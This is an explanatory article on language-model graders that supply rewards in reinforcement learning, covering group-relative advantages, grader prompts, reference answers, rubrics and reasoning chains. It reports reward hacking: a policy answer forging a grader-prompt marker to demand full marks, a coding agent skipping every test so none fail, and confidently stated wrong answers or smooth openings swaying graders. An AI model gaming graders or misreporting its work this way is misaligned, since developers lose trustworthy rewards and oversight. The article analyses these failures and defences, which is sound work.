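# Using a language model as a reward grader: the grader's prompt, numbers versus labels, and the quality of the reward

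## How a language model comes to supply the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something outside the model gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A language model's attempt is a piece of text, and much of what people want from these models, such as an explanation, advice about a symptom, or a short story, has no simple scoring formula. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used a second language model to score the text.

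The second model is the grader. It reads a task and an answer and returns a verdict, which a few lines of code convert into the reward. The model being trained is the policy. Many papers call the grader a "judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

### Once round the training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran a typical version of the loop. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and one of their two task sets held about 20,000 medical questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, graded them. A training algorithm then shifted the policy's weights a little towards the answers with high grades and away from the rest, and the updated policy answered the next batch of questions. The policy never sees a reference answer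 during this loop and learns only from which of its own attempts scored better.

To update the model, the algorithm computes the weight change that would make each sampled answer more probable, then multiplies that change by the advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than some baseline. The answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the rule in full.

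Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a further network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. That costs memory, and the prediction is hard to learn because the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or group-relative training. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the baseline:

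advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage.

Take four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. The two good answers get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the two bad ones get −1. Some other groups of four behave less obviously:

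| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Some software uses the sample version of the standard deviation, which comes out slightly larger. A worked example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has eight answers of which four are right, and gives 0.53 where the table's method would give 0.5. The advantages shrink a little and keep their signs.)

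In the last row, the four rewards are equal, so none is above or below the mean. The policy learns nothing from that question, and the computing time spent writing and grading the four answers is wasted. The formula also divides zero by zero in this case. A common fix, used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is to add a tiny constant to the standard deviation. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) normalises rewards across a batch in the same way but sets the result to zero, on the grounds that such questions are either too hard or too easy for the current policy. When the grader is a language model, the rewards may also be equal because it missed a difference in quality. Two answers to one task that receive the same reward form a tie, so training does not reinforce one over the other.

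The third row shows a drawback of the formula. Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, it discards both the level and the scale of the rewards. A harsh grader that gives 2, 2, 1, 1 out of ten trains the policy exactly as a generous one that gives 10, 10, 5, 5, so nobody has to calibrate the grader's severity. But a gap of 0.01 between rewards, which may be pure noise, also changes the policy as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

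Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Lambert points out that dividing gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses only the reward minus the mean. The policy then learns less from questions where only one attempt out of many succeeds, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

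### Three sources of reward

The simplest source of reward is a program. For a mathematics problem, it compares the policy's final answer with a known one and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not. For a coding problem, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method's usefulness depends on having a correct answer that a program can check. Many questions have no such answer. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. In their school mathematics test set, the average length of the reference answer (the known good answer supplied with each question) ranged from 34 words at elementary level to 54 at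 high school. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, it is one word.

Those exam questions all have right answers, but medical advice and creative writing are harder for a program to check. Two good replies to a worried parent may hardly share a sentence, while a dangerous reply may share most of its words with a safe one. HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, gives some idea of what a proper check involves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. Something still has to read each answer and decide which criteria it meets. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, groups creative writing with scientific reasoning as valuable tasks that programmed checks can't grade.

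A scalar reward model handles such tasks by imitating human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then add a small output layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, and train it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. Lambert describes the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The trained model then takes one answer and outputs one number, without giving reasons.

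Most of the trouble with reward models comes from the human labels they are trained on. Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles* calls human labellers the bottleneck. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model, and any new policy or product requires another round of labelling. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models of this kind tend to overfit to superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

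A prompted grader needs no training on preferences. Developers take a general-purpose language model, give it a question and an answer, and instruct it to say whether the answer is correct or to rate it from 1 to 10. To change what counts as good, they edit the instructions. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and a label from a model costs less than a cent. A single pass through 20,000 questions with 16 answers each requires 320,000 verdicts, which at Lambert's prices would cost at least $320,000 from people and less than $3,200 from a model. The human figure is a little artificial, since nobody has people grade answers at this rate during training, and developers originally built reward models so that they wouldn't have to.

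A grader may be able to teach a policy to write answers that the grader could not have written itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that people and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This advantage shrinks when the answer is a long argument, because, as Su and colleagues note, checking such an answer without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake. Checking is much easier when the grader has an expert's reference answer. In their tests with reference answers, two graders, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 across college subjects. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, since the models may share mistakes.

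Lambert reports that prompted graders have tended to score below scalar reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models. In a lecture, Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while labels from a model are consistent but biased. In training, noise partly cancels over many thousands of answers, but a consistent bias does not, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

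### One answer at a time, or two

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls it pointwise grading when the grader judges one answer alone, and pairwise grading when it compares two. Comparing more than two is called listwise grading. An influential pairwise prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the grader to compare two assistants' replies, explain its judgment briefly, and finish with A or B for the better reply, or C for a tie. It also tells the grader not to favour a reply for its length or position.

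Li and colleagues describe studies in which just reversing the order of the answers changed the ranking. The usual remedy is to ask the grader twice, swapping the order the second time, and to record a tie when the two verdicts disagree.

Group-relative training needs one number per answer. Pointwise grading supplies it directly, so 16 answers take 16 verdicts. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 verdicts, or 240 if the grader sees each pair in both orders, and someone must then decide how to turn wins and losses into rewards. But a pointwise grader never sees the other answers, so it has to apply the same standard in 16 separate readings. If it has only a few possible marks to give, many of the answers will also tie.

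### When the reward rises and the answers do not improve

Every source of reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and training optimizes the policy for that proxy. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward without getting better at the task.

Group-relative training can amplify a small bias in the grader. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers, two long and two short, and the grader is slightly biased toward length, so it gives the long ones 8 and the short ones 7. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the long answers had been right and the short ones wrong. The next answers are a little longer and the average grade rises, which looks like learning on a chart of the reward.

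One common defence is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used this penalty in a run that sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. The run raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, as measured by correct final answers. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model as the policy changed, because an old reward model may not supervise a new policy well enough. Lambert notes that many later reasoning projects have dropped the drift penalty.

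The penalty slows hacking but doesn't show whether hacking has happened. To check, developers need a measure that did not supply the reward. The medical run of Gunjal and colleagues lacked one, since GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final HealthBench test. Their policies outscored the untrained Qwen model, but some of that gain could reflect GPT-4o-mini's grading biases. Their run on science questions gives firmer evidence, because scores also rose on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

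### From a constitution to rubrics

The practice began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which described an attempt to train a harmless assistant with no human labels for harmful outputs. The researchers wrote a list of principles, and a model judged which of two answers followed them better. Those judgments were used to train a preference model, which then supplied the reward. The first well-known language-model grader therefore provided labels for a scalar reward model, not the reward itself. The same paper coined the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Lee and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in 2023. Lambert recalls early arguments over whether it worked well, and says that it eventually became the default. Better graders helped, since by Lambert's account models became usable judges only with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From late 2024, developers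 began to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria often specific to one task, and to use the grader's verdict directly as the reward. Chen and colleagues date the spread of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026.

Without a scalar model between the grader and the policy, the reward depends on the grader's prompt and on how the code reads the grader's reply. Three choices then determine most of what the policy will learn: what the grader is given besides the answer, whether its verdict is a label or a number, and whether it reasons before giving that verdict.

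## What the grader is told about the task

Developers write the grading prompt as a template, a set of fixed instructions with blanks that software fills in for each answer. It fills some blanks from the dataset, where each row holds a question and often a reference answer or a rubric. It fills at least one other blank with the answer the policy has just written.

The information filled into the grader's prompt limits which errors it can catch. A grader given only a question and an answer can spot a mistake in the reasoning or a false statement on a subject covered well in its training, but it can't detect when the answer contradicts a document or breaks a rule that was left out of the prompt.

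Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, has a typical template for the grader's prompt. UK AISI's *Model Grading* lists the template's main blanks as the question, the answer, a criterion and the grading instructions. The criterion comes from a column of the dataset. For a question about the capital of France, the criterion might be that the answer should name Paris. If a developer forgets to supply that column, the grader's prompt will have an empty criterion.

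One blank in the template holds the tested model's answer, which can imitate the template itself. For example, an answer might contain a fake "end of submission" marker followed by a line telling the grader to award full marks. Inspect therefore puts a random eight-character code on the markers around each field. It generates the code after the model has written its answer, so the model can't include it in a forged marker, and it instructs the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. Inspect is for evaluation, where a model usually gets a few tries, whereas a policy in training gets thousands and the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high score.

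### OpenAI's score-model grader

OpenAI has offered the same arrangement as a service called reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI uses them to train one of its models. OpenAI's *Graders* describes several types of grader. Some compare strings or run a Python function, while the score-model grader sends a prompt to a language model and gets a number back.

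Each blank in the prompt is a name in double curly braces that begins with `item` or `sample`. The `item` fields come from the data row, so `{{ item.reference_answer }}` inserts that row's reference answer. A row can have any columns the customer chooses, including a rubric or a source passage. The `sample` fields come from the policy's output. `{{ sample.output_text }}` inserts the output's text, and other fields hold its tool calls or audio.

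In OpenAI's worked example, the grader's instructions are to give a score of 1 if the reference and the answer match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. The prompt then gives the reference and the answer but not the question. That may be enough for one-word answers, but with longer ones the grader would lack the context to judge which differences matter.

The customer also sets a range, which is 0 to 1 in the example. If the grader returns a score outside the range, the software moves it to the nearest end. This protects training from a stray score of 50, but it can hide a mistake. If the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 and the range is still 0 to 1, every score becomes 1, every group ties, and the policy learns nothing. OpenAI suggests that a prompt can ask for −1 when an input fails some condition. If the lower limit is 0, that −1 becomes 0, the same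 score as any other bad answer.

If the grader's output isn't a number, the score is 0. Suppose three of four equally good answers score 0.8, and the fourth scores 0 because the grader's reply was garbled. Group-relative training gives the fourth answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the policy learns to avoid an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Inspect instead marks such an answer as unscored and leaves it out of the averages.

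The grader's reply has two fields. `result` holds the number that becomes the reward, and `steps` holds a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. The steps let the grader do some reasoning in writing, and the prompt can refer to them by name, for example to require a comment on the chemical bonds in a molecule. OpenAI's format lists `result` first. If a model fills in the fields in that order, it writes the steps too late for them to affect the score, though a reasoning model will have done some reasoning before it writes either field.

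OpenAI is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down its Evals product, which used the same graders for testing, on 30 November. Organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to it in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI has also scheduled the retirement of all nine models that the score-model grader supports, the last on 14 January 2027. The design is still a useful example because any training loop with a language-model grader needs a rule for each of these cases.

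### Reference answers

A reference answer lets the grader compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and three analysts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with the grader's own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

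| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Those GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The bottom row matters most because training tends to need hard questions, and a grader without a reference is weakest on those. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, it graded poorly without help and worse when shown its own wrong answer, but a human reference brought it almost up to its usual level. The average over all questions doesn't show this, especially if the grader can answer most of them.

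Group-relative training usually grades one answer at a time. In that format, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.48 with no reference answer, 0.52 with a reference it wrote itself and 0.68 with one written by a human. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.63 with human references, higher than GPT-4o with its own. Krumdick and colleagues emphasize this result, but it did not hold for pairs of answers, where Qwen's 0.56 with a human reference was below GPT-4o's 0.64.

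The reference can be a model's answer that people have checked. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared human references with checked GPT-4o answers. Agreement was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with the checked answers, and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Using checked answers could save a lot of work, since each of their new finance questions took about an hour to create.

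Language-model graders given a human reference did better than text-similarity formulas in a test by Krumdick and colleagues. The formulas picked whichever answer in the pair was closer to the reference. The best formula used a commercial embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that software can measure how close they are, and it scored 0.38. With the same references, the weakest language-model grader scored 0.50 and the strongest 0.87.

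All those questions have a correct answer. For open-ended requests, a reference is only one good reply among many, so the grader needs instructions for using it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with human ones across five datasets. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference, the graders agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time. Two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it scored 74.0% and 74.8%. A prompt that told the grader to check facts against the reference, study what made it a good reply and mark down extra material scored 79.1%.

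Weak graders gained the most from having GPT-4o's answer in the prompt. Llama 3 8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one mid-sized Qwen model got slightly worse. The answer gives a weak grader some of GPT-4o's ability, so a grader that is already strong needs a better reference. In a smaller test with human-edited references, all the frontier graders improved too.

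Giving the grader reference answers also improved training. Shi and colleagues had two small models grade their own answers, then trained each on its best and worst answer to every instruction. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a numerical reward. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 60,000 references for about $40. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the Llama model scored 73.1 after training with references and 67.5 without them, and the Qwen model scored 70.0 and 65.1. Other language models graded that test, so the scores don't show that people would prefer the results. With Qwen, the references helped much more on coding and mathematics than on creative tasks.

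### Wrong references

The chat benchmark MT-Bench includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference answer, written by GPT-4, drops a minus sign, gets 0 and wrongly places the three points on a line. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the benchmark's 40 mathematics and reasoning references were wrong or inconsistent.

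In training, a mistake like this rewards the wrong answer. If three of four answers give 3 and one gives 0, a grader that follows the reference gives them rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the policy moves strongly towards the one wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect on grading by editing good references so that they looked much the same but reached a false conclusion. Agreement with the analysts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference, and most of the errors were rejections of correct answers. With a random reference from another question, agreement was 0.50, presumably because the reference was obviously irrelevant.

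Graders can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a different name or term. They told the graders to judge by the reference alone and checked whether they accepted answers that matched the new one. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that agreed with the reference because they contradicted what it had learned in training. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement agreed with what the grader had learned.

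These two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues saw the largest drops when the replacement was absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football in answer to a question about goalkeepers. When the replacement was plausible, such as another famous goalkeeper, most graders followed the reference as instructed. The edited references in *No Free Labels* were also plausible, and the questions were hard enough that a grader might well have had low confidence in its own answer. A grader therefore tends to follow a wrong reference unless the error is obvious. Subtle errors are also the most likely to survive a quick check of the dataset.

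Overruling a reference that seems absurd is a problem when the reference is right and the grader's knowledge is out of date. The results here are fairly reassuring. On questions about fast-changing facts, Lee and colleagues found that graders mostly followed the reference, probably because they had no strong prior answer that conflicted with it. Newer models also did better, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Rewriting the prompt helped less. For GPT-4o on one dataset, firmer instructions to follow the reference cut the drop from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason first increased the drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 66.2.

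### Source documents the policy does not see

Some answers are wrong only because of what a particular text says. A user asked an assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. That reply looks careful, and a grader given only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same grader was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

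Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use this example to introduce experiments in which they changed only what the grader saw. On a benchmark of claims that may or may not follow from a document, three graders had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was less accurate than the cheapest grader with it.

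The grader doesn't need all of the source. With only the most relevant 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, and placing the right document among ten irrelevant ones lowered its performance by only two to five points. Giving it the wrong document did more harm. A plausible document of the same length on a different subject raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

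Giving the grader a reference answer as well as the source can also make it less precise. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to a news article, the grader lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. A summary can leave out most of an article and still be accurate, so a grader that compares two good summaries will find many differences that aren't errors. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer. Shi and colleagues also got useful results from references on open-ended tasks, but their graders chose the better of two replies rather than listing the faults in one.

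During training, the grader can be given source material that the policy doesn't see. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way using about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, received a question and answered from memory. The grader, GPT-OSS-20B, received the question, the answer, the passage behind the question and a rubric. Bhattarai and colleagues compare the grader to an examiner with an answer key. The policy can't earn reward by copying the passage, so it has to learn to produce answers that a source passage would support.

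This only works if someone without the passage could answer the question. If the question depends on a measurement that appears in only one report, the policy can only guess, and the grader will reward whichever guess is closest. To avoid this, Bhattarai and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to make them self-contained.

### Task-specific rubrics

A reference shows the grader one good answer, and a rubric lists what makes an answer good. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a drug interaction, recommend seeing a doctor within a day and avoid giving a dose.

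Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, but this soon becomes expensive at ten criteria per task. The usual alternative is to have a strong model write them from a trusted source. Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers, while Bhattarai and colleagues used documents. In the latter case, GPT-OSS-120B first read a document and recorded its main contribution, central concepts and style of reasoning. It then wrote questions, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A final step added expected terms and cues for checking each criterion. The model that writes the rubrics can be large and slow because it runs once per task, while the grader runs on every answer.

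Software then checked that every rubric had enough criteria and no empty fields or negative weights. These checks don't detect incorrect criteria. If the rubric writer misread a passage, the policy will learn the misreading, although the grader also has the passage and might notice the conflict.

Training raised the policy's score on unseen rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%. Part of that rise could be reward hacking, because the same model graded the answers in training and in this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they had not compared it with human graders. Scores also rose on four tests with answer keys. The largest gains were on two sets of graduate-level science questions. On one of them, GPQA-Diamond, the score rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. Its questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing. The results come from a single training run.

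*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared the effect of giving the grader criteria with that of giving it a reference answer. The full template contained the task, the answer to be graded, a reference answer that would score 5, and criteria describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. The study removed the criteria, the reference or both, and measured how well the grader's scores correlated with human scores on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of tasks with handwritten criteria.

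| Grader | Both | Criteria only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.591 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.555 | 0.346 |

Criteria mattered more than the reference for both graders. Removing the reference from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its performance by 0.028 and removing the criteria lowered it by 0.075, but removing both lowered it by 0.179, well over the sum. The two overlap because either one gives the grader a rough idea of what a good answer contains. A developer who can provide only one therefore still gets most of the benefit, and the criteria are the better choice on these tasks.

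GPT-4o graded about as consistently without criteria or a reference answer as it did with both. Over five gradings of the same answers, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.896 without them and 0.908 with them. High consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a grader may be applying the same wrong standard each time.

Describing the scale in more detail doesn't always help. When Yamauchi and colleagues kept only the descriptions of scores 1 and 5, the grader's scores correlated with human scores as well as they did with all five descriptions, or slightly better. Someone writing a scale by hand probably doesn't need to describe the middle scores.

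### Written rules of behaviour

A behaviour policy is a document of rules for how a model should act, such as when to refuse a request or how to discuss self-harm. ("Policy" here does not mean the model being trained.) Unlike a reference answer or a rubric, which usually belongs to one task, a behaviour policy covers thousands of tasks, so developers can write it into the fixed part of the template or select the relevant chapter for each row.

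*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) is an early example, in which OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to recall and apply written safety specifications. During reinforcement learning, a grader that could see the specifications scored the policy's answers, while the policy had to rely on what it had learned of them earlier. The design is the same as in the scientific run of Bhattarai and colleagues, except that the grader had rules instead of a source passage.

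If the prompt includes the developer's rules, the grader can penalise a helpful, accurate answer that the developer doesn't want. Without them, it judges by its own idea of good behaviour. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard grader templates have no place for the system prompt or the rules that the model was supposed to follow. They tested the effect of this gap on tasks with explicit constraints, where the model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised its answers using comments from a grader that hadn't seen the task, they met 70%. When it was told to revise without any comments, they met 87%. In a smaller follow-up, the grader saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if they were in a system prompt, and its comments did nearly as much harm. This is indirect evidence about training, because the model revised its answers but its weights did not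 change. But a policy in training also moves towards whatever the grader scores highly, and does so over many more rounds.

A rule can also depend on facts that the grader doesn't have. Inspect's documentation includes a template for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. The template has no criterion column because the same rule applies to every row. An answer passes if it corrects the user's mistake and fails if it agrees with it. The grader has to determine on its own whether the user was mistaken, so on obscure subjects it could reward a policy for contradicting people who were right. A column stating the correct fact would fix this, but someone would have to fill it in for every row.

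### Testing the prompt before training

A training run may use a faulty prompt hundreds of thousands of times, so it is worth testing the prompt on a few dozen answers first. OpenAI recommends collecting answers from both models and experts, along with the grade each deserves. The developer runs the grader on these answers and checks the order of its scores. If experts put answer A above B and B above C, the grader should too, and a tie between A and B fails the test. The grader's overall severity doesn't matter under group-relative training.

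Some answers of known quality, which can be used to check a grader, take no extra work to write. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, gives its graders three for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The solution to a different case has the structure and vocabulary of good legal writing but doesn't address the problem, so a high score would mean that the grader is rewarding style. The reference solution is a weaker check, because it is also in the graders' prompts and they only need to match the two texts.

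Controls like these catch a broken prompt, but the grader has the harder task of separating 16 answers from one policy to the same question, most of which will be similar. Krumdick and colleagues suggest that pairs were easier for their graders than single answers partly because each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from two different models, often of very different quality. A realistic test set should therefore include several answers from the policy to the same question.

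Two prompts with the same accuracy can also make opposite mistakes, one passing wrong answers and the other failing right ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. The design of the grader rarely changed its accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. It helps to count the two kinds of error separately, to look separately at the questions that the grader can't answer itself, and to repeat the whole test whenever the grader model changes, as customers of OpenAI's service would have had to do anyway because of the retirement dates.

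The developer then reads the cases that the grader got wrong. It may have failed a correct answer for using different units, or passed an empty one because the criterion only prohibited errors. OpenAI advises fixing the prompt and adding each such case to the test set, so that the developer will notice if a later edit brings the error back. It also suggests putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the prompt. Any answer that appears in the prompt is no longer a fair test of it, and a prompt edited until it passes the same thirty answers may work only on those thirty. The developer should keep some of the graded answers out of the editing and use them for a last check before training starts.

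## What the grader is asked to judge: parts of the answer, criteria and strictness

A policy's output often contains more than its answer. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and an agent also makes tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. The developer chooses which parts to include in the grader's prompt and what the grader should look for in them.

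### Final text, fields and actions

The smallest part of an answer to grade is a single field. When Gunjal and colleagues tested their trained policies on multiple-choice science questions, a program searched each response for a boxed option letter. GPT-4o read the response only if the program found no letter, and then answered yes or no to whether the response gave the correct option. Grading only the boxed letter keeps the rest of the response from affecting the grade, but it works only when that field contains everything that matters.

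In most open-ended tasks, the grader reads the whole final text. For an agent, the final message is not enough, because it is only the agent's own account of what it did. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes coding agents that had to make a set of tests pass. One added a few lines that skipped every test. It could then have accurately reported that no test had failed, so a grader has to see the edits to the code.

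Even a short factual answer can mislead through its tone. For its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would notice various kinds of reward hacking during training. The monitoring caught about 90% of them, but one it did not reliably catch was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

### How a visible chain of thought changes the verdict

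A chain of thought seems like useful evidence for a grader, since a teacher can often find the first mistake in a student's working. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether graders use it that way. Models answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, writing a chain of thought for each. Graders then judged the answers with and without the chain. They had no reference answer and could not reason before replying. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, which counted as a pass, and "uncertain" otherwise. Another model checked which answers were correct by comparing them with the datasets' own.

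The table gives the results for one small grader, Qwen3-8B, on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote to Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions.

| Share of all answers | Answer only | Answer and chain |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 63.8% | 93.6% |
| Verdict agreed with the truth | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Wrong but passed | 36.8% | 58.4% |
| Correct but failed | 8.6% | 0.4% |

Only 35.6% of these answers were correct. Without the chain, the grader passed 76% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones, a gap of 19 points. With the chain, it passed 99% and 91%, a gap of 8 points.

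Group-relative training would suffer more than the fall in agreement suggests, because answers tie when nearly everything passes. If the verdicts on eight answers were independent, all eight would pass about 3% of the time without the chain and 59% of the time with it. (Answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so both figures would be higher in practice.)

Stronger graders sometimes judged more accurately when they saw the chain. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Qwen3-8B's answers to the same set of questions, its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% without the chain to 84.0% with it. It passed far fewer wrong answers, but its wrongful rejections rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of all answers. Some of the right answers it rejected may have had faulty working. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that right answers with faulty working are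 common, and more common on harder problems.

The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and chains. GPT-4o's agreement on Natural Questions fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer. A grader that works on a weak policy's chains may therefore fail as training improves the policy.

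Tu and colleagues also tested how much the graders responded to style. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the freezing point of water, into reasoning chains written by Qwen3-8B and left the answers unchanged. When the sentences came at the start of the chain, the pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with Qwen3-8B as the grader and from 48.6% to 18.4% with GPT-4o. When they came at the end, the rates fell only to 86.0% and 39.2%. A policy trained with such a grader could learn to earn a higher reward by opening its reasoning smoothly.

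On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the chains. This is weak evidence of better grading, because 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a grader that passed everything would have scored 94.0%. With the chains, Qwen3-8B passed 99.0% of the answers. On a small set of competition problems with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

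All these graders had to answer without reasoning first and without a reference. Either might make them harder to sway, but the study didn't test this.

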